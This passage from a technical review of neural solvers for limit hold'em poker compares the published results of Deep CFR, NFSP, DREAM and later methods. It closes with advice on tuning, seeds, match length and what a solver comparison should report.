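For example, Bob has three nines on the turn, and Ann has bet. If the network predicts advantages of −1 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, Bob calls a quarter of the time and raises otherwise. In this traversal Ann holds her pair of queens, so folding loses 6 chips, calling wins 14 and raising wins 18. Bob's current strategy is worth 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 18 = 17 chips. The program subtracts 17 from each result and stores advantages of −23, −3 and +1. If Ann held three queens in another traversal, raising would look much worse.

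Averaged over many traversals, the advantages that Deep CFR stores are proportional to the regrets that CFR would keep in its table. CFR multiplies each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent lead to that position. Deep CFR doesn't need this step, because it visits likely positions more often and so stores more results for them.

Each memory holds up to 40 million entries. Once a memory is full, the program uses reservoir sampling, which replaces old entries at random so that the memory remains an even sample of the whole run. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent entries instead, exploitability stopped falling once the memory filled up.

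Their regret bound can't give a useful exploitability figure because it multiplies the network's error term by the number of information sets, which is more than 700 million per player in FHP.

### Deep CFR on flop hold'em

Brown and colleagues measured exact exploitability in FHP and found 37 mbb/g for Deep CFR and 47 for NFSP. These figures are sums over the two seats, so the averages are 18.5 and 23.5. The comparison was reasonably fair to NFSP, which used the same network design as Deep CFR and was represented by its best result from a sweep of settings. Five runs of Deep CFR had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the 10 mbb/g gap.

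Deep CFR also needed far fewer samples than NFSP, but its advantage in wall-clock time was smaller because both methods spend most of their time training networks. Brown and colleagues measured the spread between runs at 450 iterations. By then, Deep CFR has played through 9 million partial hands and taken 3.6 million training steps on 10,000 examples each, or 4,000 examples per partial hand. A chart with nodes touched on the horizontal axis leaves out nearly all of this training.

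The choice of game also affects whether Deep CFR saves memory. Brown and colleagues allow three bets on the flop, which leaves FHP with 72 million information sets after merging suits. Plain CFR needs about 3 GB to store that table. Deep CFR's three memories can hold 120 million entries in total, more than the number of information sets. The finished strategy is very small, but training doesn't save memory compared with a table in FHP. In HULHE, it would save an enormous amount.

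Brown and colleagues also compared Deep CFR with abstraction-based solutions. Deep CFR ended up about as exploitable as an abstraction with 3.6 million groups, with fewer samples. It used two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples than a solver for the lossless version of the game, but its exploitability levels off, while the lossless solver's can keep falling toward zero.

The exploitability at which Deep CFR levels off depends on how it is trained. Fewer traversals per iteration slowed its convergence but led to the same final exploitability. Fewer training steps raised the final exploitability without changing the speed. Two other choices made a difference of about 50% each: training the network from scratch on every iteration instead of updating the old one, and playing the highest-regret action when no regret is positive. If either had been left out, Deep CFR would have finished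 at around 55 mbb/g, behind NFSP. Its lead over NFSP therefore depends on the whole method, not just the switch from fictitious play to CFR.

### The figures of 37

Three results in the table are 37 mbb/g, but each comes from a different game. Deep CFR reached that figure in FHP, CFR-BR (the worst-case training method) in HULHE, and Brown and colleagues' version of NFSP, covered in the first section, in Leduc. Because the games differ, the match between Deep CFR and CFR-BR doesn't show that a small network equalled the best abstraction-based strategy of its day.

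| Solver | Game | Published figure (mbb/g) | Convention | Averaged over seats (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | FHP | 37 | Sum | 18.5 |
| CFR-BR | HULHE | 37 | Average | 37 |
| NFSP, rerun by Brown and colleagues | Leduc | 37 | Average | 37 |

Deep CFR and CFR-BR can only be compared by running both on the same game. Converting the units makes Deep CFR look twice as good, but that conclusion is no more justified than calling them equal. FHP leaves out the rounds in which players make most of HULHE's decisions and bet most of the money, and no conversion factor can account for that.

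### Deep CFR's matches in the full game

For HULHE, Brown and colleagues gave each network 16 times as many training examples per iteration as in FHP. They then played Deep CFR and NFSP against each other and against CFR solutions of three abstractions. Results are in mbb/g, with margins of ±2.

| Opponent | Deep CFR's winnings | NFSP's winnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, 3.3 million groups | +6 | −40 | 46 |
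| Abstraction, 33 million groups | −6 | −49 | 43 |
| Abstraction, 330 million groups | −11 | −55 | 44 |
| Each other | +43 | −43 | |

Deep CFR does 43 to 46 mbb/g better than NFSP against each abstraction, and it beats NFSP directly by 43 mbb/g. These figures agree within the margin of about ±3 on each difference. The results also fit a single rating for each agent, with 0 for the largest abstraction, −5.5 for the middle one, −16 for the smallest, −11 for Deep CFR and −55 for NFSP. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts the result of their match, and all seven predictions are within 1 mbb/g of the published figures.

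That is good evidence that the matches measured something stable, and that Deep CFR plays better than NFSP against opponents of this kind. It doesn't show how exploitable either agent is. The losses set only lower bounds on exploitability, about 11 mbb/g for Deep CFR and 55 mbb/g for NFSP. The table gives no upper bound, because a flaw that none of the other four agents triggered would not change any result.

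The opponents were probably very exploitable, like Johanson and colleagues' twelve CFR strategies, whose match results were unrelated to their exploitability. Deep CFR could be exploitable for 50 mbb/g or for 300 and still get the results in this table.

An exact exploitability calculation was feasible, at roughly 16 GPU-days. It would be the most useful addition to the paper because it would show whether a network that learns its own groupings avoids the overfitting that makes abstraction-based strategies so exploitable.

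### The comparison with Polaris

Brown and colleagues also note that Polaris used abstractions of up to about 300 million groups in 2007 and beat the professionals by about 52 ± 10 mbb/g after correction for luck. Deep CFR loses only 11 mbb/g to an abstraction of similar size. Brown and colleagues leave the subtraction to the reader, but it suggests that Deep CFR would beat professionals by about 41 mbb/g.

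The subtraction assumes the ratings are additive, but the evidence for that comes from five programs that all approximate an equilibrium, and human professionals make different mistakes. Polaris also wasn't a single strategy. Two abstractions with the same number of groups can differ a lot in quality. Brown and colleagues used grouping methods developed after Polaris, so their abstraction is probably stronger than Polaris's, which would make the comparison too harsh on Deep CFR.

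The 52 is also less certain than it looks, because the pooled 95% interval for 2007 was ±27, not ±10. Deep CFR would quite plausibly have beaten them, but the size of an abstraction isn't enough to show that.

### Doing without the average network

Deep CFR trains neural networks to approximate both the advantages and the average strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes the second approximation by saving the advantage network from every iteration. Before each hand, the agent picks one saved network at random, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and plays the whole hand with it.

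The agent must use the same network for the whole hand. If one network always folds certain weak cards before the flop and another always raises them, only the second ever reaches the river with those cards, so only its river play should count. An agent that picked a new network on the river would sometimes use the first, which had learned little about a position it never reaches.

A network with under 100,000 parameters takes less than 400 KB of storage, so even 25,000 of them would fit in 10 GB.

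Steinberger's experiment isolates one change well. Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR train their advantage networks in the same way, so he had them share the same networks and varied only the averaging step. This kept differences between training runs from affecting the comparison. In Leduc, he chose settings that favoured Deep CFR, with networks and memories that were very large for the game. Single Deep CFR was still less exploitable, and it also won their one-on-one poker matches. These results count only against Deep CFR's averaging step, and Brown and colleagues' paper mentions the saved-network method as an alternative.

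The agent is harder to evaluate because the program has to run every saved network to find the exact probabilities at one information set, weighting each network by how likely it was to reach that set. With 450 networks, evaluation on HULHE would take about 20 GPU-years instead of 16 GPU-days. On FHP it would still take only about an hour.

### Learning without a simulator

Deep CFR has another advantage over NFSP that the comparison in FHP doesn't isolate. Deep CFR tries every action at a decision by returning to the same position several times with the same cards. This requires a perfect simulator of the game, whereas NFSP learns from hands played once from start to finish.

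Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, tested Single Deep CFR without the simulator by making it sample one action at each decision. It performed poorly, which they attributed to noise in its estimates. In the earlier example of Bob's decision on the turn, suppose he calls with probability 1/4 and wins 14 chips. An unbiased estimate has to divide by that probability, so the program scores calling at 56 chips when it samples the call and at zero when it samples anything else. These estimates are correct on average but vary widely.

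DREAM trains an extra network to predict the value of each action and divides only the prediction error by the action's sampling probability. During training, this network has access to both players' cards. If it predicts 12 chips for calling, the estimate is 12 + (14 − 12) / 0.25 = 20 when Bob calls and 12 when he doesn't. The estimates still average 14 but are much less noisy. DIVAT uses the same principle when it corrects match results for the cards dealt.

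Steinberger and colleagues tested DREAM in Leduc and in flop hold'em, where they report the best results among methods that need no simulator, and results competitive with some that use one. Doing without a simulator hardly matters for HULHE, because the rules are known and anyone can write one. But Deep CFR uses a simulator and NFSP does not, so Deep CFR's win over NFSP includes any advantage the simulator gave it.

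### Two smaller studies

*D2CFR* (2021) uses a dueling network, in which one part estimates how good the situation is and another how the actions compare, and adds a module that corrects the value estimates early in training. The study reports lower exploitability than Deep CFR in Leduc and better results in matches. It measures exploitability only in Leduc, on the grounds that the calculation is possible only in small games, although it had been possible in larger ones for ten years.

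Each of its matches lasted 10,000 games. In HULHE, that many independent hands give a 95% interval of ±98 mbb/g, and duplicate play would narrow it only to about ±50. Even the 43 mbb/g difference between Deep CFR and NFSP would be smaller than either margin of error.

*Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) tested its solver on both FHP and HULHE, with the same betting rules that Brown and colleagues used. In bootstrap learning, a network's training targets include an earlier network's predictions. The paper also plots Deep CFR's exploitability in FHP for different numbers of training steps. More papers should do this, because the number of steps determined where Deep CFR's exploitability levelled off, and a competing solver trained for too few steps will look worse than it is.

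### Discounted variants against rule-based players

CFR+ and its descendants are much faster than plain CFR, but Deep CFR can't simply adopt their update rules. If an action's regret is −3 on one pass and +2 on the next, CFR+ resets the −3 to zero and ends with 2. In the opposite order, it ends with 0. Deep CFR's memory contains the same two numbers either way, so a network trained on their average has the same target for both orders.

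Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, get around this by training each new network on the new results plus the previous network's output, which is slightly discounted and set to zero where it is negative. They empty the memory of advantages on every iteration and use DREAM's method of noise reduction. Of their two solvers, VR-DeepDCFR+ and VR-DeepPDCFR+, the second also predicts the next iteration's advantages.

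They measured exact exploitability in eight small games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice, with four runs per method. Their solvers converged faster than DREAM and a one-action version of Deep CFR in most of the games. However, they chose two of their solvers' settings by comparing final exploitability across a grid of 25 combinations, while the rival methods mostly used settings from earlier papers.

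For FHP, Xu and colleagues switched to matches, citing the size of the game, and played 20,000 hands against five rule-based agents. Each agent estimates its chance of winning against a random hand and then follows a fixed style, such as raising with almost anything or folding most hands. Xu and colleagues report average winnings in chips, with a big blind of 100, and the table shows the converted figures.

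| Solver | Average winnings against the five agents (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR, one action sampled | −78 ± 14 |
| DREAM | −20 ± 31 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 116 ± 12 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 113 ± 9 |

Xu and colleagues compare the gap with the 50 mbb/g that counts as a large difference in skill between professionals. But much of what a solver wins against these five agents depends on how badly they play, just as PULPO's title depended on Littlerock. Nobody knows what a perfect strategy would win from them. The new solvers would look excellent if it were 120 mbb/g and mediocre if it were 400. The whole of FHP fits in a 3 GB table, so a near-equilibrium strategy could have played the same hands and settled the question.

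We can learn more about exploitability from the losses than from the wins. If Deep CFR lost 78 mbb/g on average, at least one of the five agents won that much from it. Assuming equal time in both seats, its exploitability was therefore at least about 78 mbb/g, or 156 when summed over the two seats, as in the figure of 37 that Brown and colleagues reported. This version of Deep CFR was thus at least three or four times as exploitable as theirs. It sampled a single action at each decision and used a different, simpler network, so beating it shows little about the original.

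The new solvers' winnings put no limit on their own exploitability, and whether they beat 37 is unknown.

Brown and colleagues found that updating the old network instead of training from scratch made Deep CFR about 50% more exploitable. In later experiments, VR-DeepDCFR+ kept its old network and still converged faster than methods that start afresh, so training from scratch helps Deep CFR but isn't a general rule. The results differ because Deep CFR's network has to fit an average over all past iterations, while VR-DeepDCFR+'s network only has to add the latest results to its predecessor's output.

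### Embedding CFR and equal memory

Embedding CFR, introduced by Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, stores regrets in a table, as abstraction-based solvers do, but doesn't force each hand into one group. Instead, a network trained beforehand on hand strength assigns every hand a set of weights over a fixed number of "advisors". A hand might have 70% of its weight on advisor 12 and 30% on advisor 40. The hand's strategy is the weighted mix of the advisors' strategies, and its regrets are divided among the advisors in the same proportions. An ordinary abstraction is the special case in which every hand has all its weight on one advisor.

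Fu and colleagues discuss HULHE, but they ran their experiment on Numeral211 hold'em, a game with 40 cards, one private card each and three betting rounds. Every method had 225 groups or advisors in the second round and 396 in the third, about a tenth of the number of distinct hands in each round. Embedding CFR became less exploitable than three abstraction methods over 1,024 iterations, each of about a million sampled hands. Fu and colleagues tried three settings for each abstraction method and showed the best.

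"Equal memory" here means equal numbers of groups and advisors, and does not account for the network's size or for running time. An ordinary abstraction reads one row of its table to find a hand's strategy, while Embedding CFR runs a network and then combines 225 or 396 rows, so comparing them at equal iterations probably favoured Embedding CFR. The result is decent evidence that soft groupings waste less information than hard ones at the same table size. It is unclear whether this holds in HULHE, which has far more distinct hands. A CFR-BR run in each abstraction would have helped separate the quality of the groupings from overfitting.

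### What later comparisons found

Neural CFR has kept its advantage over fictitious self-play in later tests. In the eight games Xu and colleagues tested, the neural CFR methods generally converged faster than NFSP, including the methods that, like NFSP, did not use a simulator. NFSP also turned out to be better than its first results suggested. Brown and colleagues' version, which used a different network design, was much less exploitable in Leduc than the original.

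Deep CFR has proved harder to reproduce. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of fast game environments with reference implementations of several solvers, found that Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc. That is a short run, and the settings may have been poor, but ordinary CFR solves Leduc in seconds. If Deep CFR needs careful tuning in such a small game, one group's results in HULHE are worth rerunning independently.

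*BluffJAX* also compares two versions of NFSP with ReBeL, a solver that combines neural networks with search during play, in heads-up hold'em. Every agent plays against the same pretrained ReBeL agent, and ReBeL performs best. This choice of opponent weakens the comparison because programs that share a method tend to share weaknesses, so a ReBeL agent is unlikely to exploit another ReBeL agent's errors as much as it exploits NFSP's.

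## Setting up and reporting a comparison

The first step in comparing two HULHE solvers is to write down the question the comparison should answer, because the choice of main measure depends on it. Most solvers will come out ahead on at least one of exploitability, match results and training cost, and researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results will tend to choose the one that favours their own solver.

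| Question | Leading measure |
|---|---|
| Which finished strategy is closest to perfect play? | Exact exploitability |
| Which agent will win more in a particular competition? | Matches against the agents likely to enter |
| Which solver suits someone with 5,000 core-hours? | Exploitability after 5,000 core-hours, tuning included |
| Does a change to an algorithm help? | Exploitability curves with and without the change, over several training runs |

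### Rules, units and inputs

Both solvers have to play the same game, and the cap on bets is the detail most likely to differ. A solver trained with a cap of three bets on the flop needs to be retrained before it is compared under the four-bet rules.

Units can change even within one piece of software. *BluffJAX* gives rewards in big blinds for limit hold'em, big bets for seven-card stud and chips for no-limit. Its exploitability figures for an agent that plays at random, 0.4583 chips in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc, match those from other libraries, so they are useful for checking a new set-up. A program that prints twice those numbers is adding the two seats' values instead of averaging them.

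The information each agent receives is also worth checking. In the limit hold'em game in *BluffJAX*, the agent receives one list of 52 yes-or-no values that marks its private cards and the public cards together. A player with K♠ Q♠ on a flop of Q♥ 7♣ 2♠ therefore gets the same list as a player with 7♣ 2♠ on a flop of K♠ Q♠ Q♥. Unless the network retains information about its cards from before the flop, it must play the two hands identically. The input also counts the raises in each round without recording who made them. These inputs act as an abstraction that wasn't chosen for its quality, and more training won't remove the errors it causes. If one solver gets these inputs and the other gets the full history, the comparison mostly measures the difference in inputs.

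### Finding opponents

Any match should include a near-equilibrium strategy as one of the opponents, because nobody designed it to beat either solver and its own weaknesses are too small to affect the result much. Cepheus is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to use. The University of Alberta announced the program in *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) and invited the public to look up its strategy and play against it on a website. Researchers should check that the site still runs before relying on it. It was built for people and plays matches of 100 hands, so two million hands would take 20,000 matches.

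Downloading Cepheus isn't a simple alternative because the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *CFR+* (2017) page provides the solver's source code under an open licence, but not the finished strategy. Rebuilding the strategy would take 900 core-years on machines like those used originally.

Solving one abstraction twice, with ordinary CFR and with CFR-BR, provides two test opponents and takes less computation than finding a near-equilibrium strategy. CFR tends to give the stronger match player and CFR-BR the less exploitable one, so a solver that does well against both is less likely to be benefiting from how one opponent plays. This substitute is hard to justify in flop hold'em, where a near-equilibrium strategy fits in memory.

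Random and rule-based agents are poor benchmark opponents. An agent that always raises wins 750 mbb/g from one that always folds. Cepheus would win less, because it folds its weakest hands as dealer before the opponent can fold. Ranking agents by their winnings against always-fold would therefore put always-raise, a very poor strategy, above Cepheus, which is nearly perfect. Cleverer rule-based opponents cause the same problem less obviously, as in the previous section's FHP matches. Random and rule-based agents are still useful for finding bugs, because a solver that loses to one certainly has a problem.

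### What the open tools provide

OpenSpiel includes an exploitability calculation and many reference algorithms, and its configurable poker game can run limit hold'em. But its general-purpose best-response code ran out of memory on a 256 GB machine in games with 6 million to 27 million information sets. It cannot handle HULHE, which is much larger, so a researcher would still have to write the public tree walk.

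RLCard, a toolkit for training agents on card games, comes with one ready-made opponent for limit hold'em, a rule-based program. Its ready-made CFR opponent plays only Leduc. The easiest limit hold'em result to produce with RLCard is therefore a match against a weak opponent.

PokerRL is a better starting point for neural solvers. LucasCJYSDL's *Hierarchical Deep CFR*, a research codebase built on it, includes the games Leduc, FHP and HULHE, along with versions of DREAM, NFSP and Deep CFR. PokerRL's main drawback is that its code last changed in March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, so getting it to run with current libraries may take some work.

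None of these tools seems to include an exact HULHE evaluator or a near-equilibrium HULHE opponent. Publishing either would help the field more than publishing another solver.

### Tuning both solvers equally

The best evidence on how much tuning matters comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025). *Policy gradient* methods, of which PPO is the best known, train a network directly by making actions more likely when they lead to better results. Papers on games with hidden information had usually included PPO as a weak baseline, because an agent learning against itself was thought to cycle through strategies instead of approaching an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned it properly.

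They compared seven algorithms:

- PPO and two relatives, PPG and MMD. MMD also pulls the strategy toward a fixed reference strategy and limits the size of each update.
- NFSP, the fictitious self-play method from the previous section.
- PSRO, which repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of its earlier strategies.
- ESCHER, a neural form of CFR that learns without a simulator.
- R-NaD.

The five games were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players can't see each other's pieces. All have millions of information sets, but are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly in a minute or two.

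For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings, mostly by multiplying each setting's default value by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained every combination for 10 million steps from each of three random seeds, then retrained the five best from ten new seeds each. The whole study included 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, and used over 345,000 CPU-hours.

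With equal tuning, the old baselines PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability and were roughly level with one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Head-to-head results showed much the same pattern.

The entropy bonus, a small reward that policy gradient methods usually include to keep the choice of action random, probably explains much of the change. The best average results came with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with library defaults could therefore have concluded in good faith that it doesn't work in these games. Xu and colleagues also describe policy gradient methods as sensitive to their settings, a drawback for users. Plotting the results for all 50 combinations, as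 Rudolph and colleagues did, shows readers how hard it is to get a good result.

*BluffJAX* found the more traditional ranking in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where PPO combined with fictitious self-play was less exploitable than PPO alone. Those games are thousands of times smaller, and the two studies may have used quite different settings, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Why the winner needs new seeds

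Picking the best of many noisy results makes a solver look better than it is. Suppose 50 settings are all equally good, and exploitability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 mbb/g. If researchers average three runs per setting and keep the best average, that setting will look about 6.5 mbb/g better than it really is. With five settings, the error is about 3.4 mbb/g, so a solver tried with 50 settings would seem to beat an identical solver tried with five by about 3 mbb/g.

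Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes the error from selecting lucky runs. The solvers still need equal tuning, because more attempts also find settings that really are better.

The number of final seeds needed depends on how small a difference matters. Brown and colleagues' runs of Deep CFR had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g. With that much variation, five runs of each solver would give a 95% interval of about ±3.3 mbb/g on the difference between their averages, enough to confirm a gap of 10 mbb/g but not a gap of 2. A solver that uses no random sampling, such as CFR+, needs only one run.

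### Where equal tuning can still be unequal

Rudolph and colleagues expected policy gradient methods to perform best, and they tuned the competing methods themselves. They acknowledge this conflict and published every run. They checked their software by reproducing earlier results for NFSP and MMD. They also reran PSRO with up to 20 times more training per best response, which made it perform worse.

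The search ranges may still have favoured the winners. The policy gradient methods started from an entropy bonus of 0.05, which an earlier paper on MMD had found to work. NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc. Its default learning rate, which sets how far the network moves on each update, was 0.01, so the search probably never went below 0.00125. NFSP might have done better with a rate near PPO's default of 0.00025. The search ranges are a less likely explanation for ESCHER's poor results, because its defaults came from two similar games.

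The study also doesn't settle the ranking for HULHE. None of its games is poker, and HULHE has about 500,000 times as many information sets as the largest of them. Deep CFR wasn't among the seven algorithms tested. Rudolph and colleagues warn that they tested only one method from each rival family and that exploitability was probably still falling when training stopped. Yu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to leave simulator-free CFR methods out of their comparison, although ESCHER was the only such method the study tested. Poor results in another study are a weak reason to leave a method out of a comparison.

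A table-based solver is also worth including as a baseline. On the version of Dark Hex where a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, while a table-based CFR variant reached 0.001 in 512 passes. Neural solvers are useful for games too big for tables, but when a game fits in a table, readers should know how far the networks are behind the table-based solver.

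Copying the whole design to HULHE would take 200 runs per solver, so a solver that needs 2,000 core-hours per run would use 400,000 core-hours, or about 46 core-years. A sensible compromise is to search in flop hold'em and then test the best few settings in HULHE. The right settings may change with the size of the game, so each solver should also get the same small number of trials in HULHE.

If one solver needs ten times as much computation per run as the other, researchers can equalize the number of trials or the total computation, but not both. For someone deciding what to run, equal total computation is fairer, because failed trials use as much computation as successful ones. In either case, the report should give the number of trials and the total computation.

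### Recording quality against cost

Two solvers' exploitability curves can cross, so researchers should save a copy of each strategy every time the training compute doubles, for example after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 core-hours.

For a small solver, calculating exact exploitability for every copy would take far more computation than training did. Researchers can calculate it exactly at the two or three most important budgets, fill in the budgets in between with a lower bound that takes less computation, and label each point as exact or a lower bound.

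Some neural solvers need a separate run for each budget, as Zhang and colleagues' versions of CFR do. For example, Rudolph and colleagues' version of PPO gradually lowers its learning rate over the planned length of training, so a copy saved mid-run hasn't had the final, smaller updates.

Equal numbers of training hands don't mean equal computation either. In *BluffJAX*, ReBeL and the two versions of NFSP each trained on 10 million samples, but ReBeL also solves small parts of the game during training, so each sample takes more computation.

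Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, reports running times well, although the game is only three-player Kuhn poker. Ganzfried names the processor and software versions, says each entry is one run, and lists the steps that the times exclude. Earlier work solved a reduced version of the game in 2.47 seconds, and Ganzfried's run on a similar model took 9.74 seconds, but Ganzfried warns that this isn't a controlled comparison. Comparing a rival solver's published time with a new time for one's own has the same weakness, which can be fixed by running both solvers on the same machine.

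### Choosing the length of the match

A match should be long enough to detect the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *General information* page estimates that confirming an edge of 50 mbb/g takes around 50,000 hands when players simply count chips. A duplicate match needs about a million deals, or two million hands, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 mbb/g, and more than six million deals for 2 mbb/g.

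Researchers should fix the number of hands before the match starts. If they keep playing until the confidence interval for the win rate excludes zero, one of two equal agents will eventually appear to win. Both agents also need to play the same number of hands in each seat, which a duplicate match guarantees.

A match's confidence interval accounts for variation in the cards dealt but not for variation between training runs. For neural solvers, it is therefore better to divide the hands among several independently trained copies of each solver than to play them all with one copy of each.

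### An invented example

In this invented example, solver A reaches an exploitability of 60 mbb/g after 2,000 core-hours, and solver B reaches 45 mbb/g after 20,000. In a duplicate match between the finished strategies, A beats B by 4 ± 3 mbb/g (95% confidence interval).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which finished strategy loses less to its best response? | B, by 15 mbb/g |
| Which wins when they play each other? | A, by roughly 1 to 7 mbb/g |
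| Which wins more from other opponents? | Unknown |
| Which solver is better with 2,000 core-hours? | Unknown until someone measures B at 2,000 |
| Which solver is better with 20,000 core-hours? | Unknown until someone runs A for 20,000 |

The exploitability and head-to-head results don't contradict each other. Given the exploitability figures, A's match result against B could have been anywhere from −60 to +45. B may be giving up match winnings to be less exploitable, as CFR-BR does.

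Suppose the researchers stop B at 2,000 core-hours and find an exploitability of 90 mbb/g. A is better at that budget by 30 mbb/g. Whether B is better at 20,000 core-hours depends on how A's exploitability changes with more computation. If it falls like one over the square root of the computation, A would reach 19 mbb/g and beat B at both budgets. If A uses an abstraction, its exploitability might stay near 60 mbb/g or even rise.

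If the stopped B has an exploitability of 50 mbb/g instead, B is better than A on the same training budget, and the other 18,000 core-hours lowered its exploitability by only 5 mbb/g. The original summary, "B is less exploitable but costs ten times as much", would then have been misleading. In either case the researchers have to replay the match, because the 4 ± 3 result is for the fully trained B.

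Including tuning could again change which solver took less compute. If the researchers tried 30 settings for A at 2,000 core-hours each before a final run of 2,000, A took 62,000 core-hours in total. If B ran once with published defaults, it took 20,000.

### What to report

| Item | What to state | How a reader would notice that it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The leading measure, chosen before the runs | The headline result uses a different measure for each rival |
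| Rules | Blinds, bets allowed per round, number of information sets | The paper says only "limit hold'em" |
| Units | mbb/g, averaged or summed over the seats | No formula, and no figure for a random or always-fold agent |
| Strategy | Which version plays: average, last or most likely action | Exploitability is for one version and match results for another |
| Type of figure | Exact value or lower bound, and the exploiter's result on known agents | An "exploitability" below zero, or no mention of how anyone computed it |
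| Opponents | How each was made, and its exploitability if known | Every opponent is random, rule-based or from the same method |
| Tuning | Settings tried, ranges and computation for each solver | A detailed search for the new method, and defaults for the rivals |
| Seeds | Number of final runs, separate from the tuning runs | One curve with no spread, or the same runs used to choose and to score |
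| Cost | Hardware, total core-hours or GPU-hours, and results at several budgets | Only iterations or samples, or only an end point |
| Match | Deals, hands, seats, correction for luck and the interval's confidence level | A bare "±", or "games" that could mean deals or hands |
| Files | Code, saved strategies and hand logs | Nobody outside the group could repeat the evaluation |
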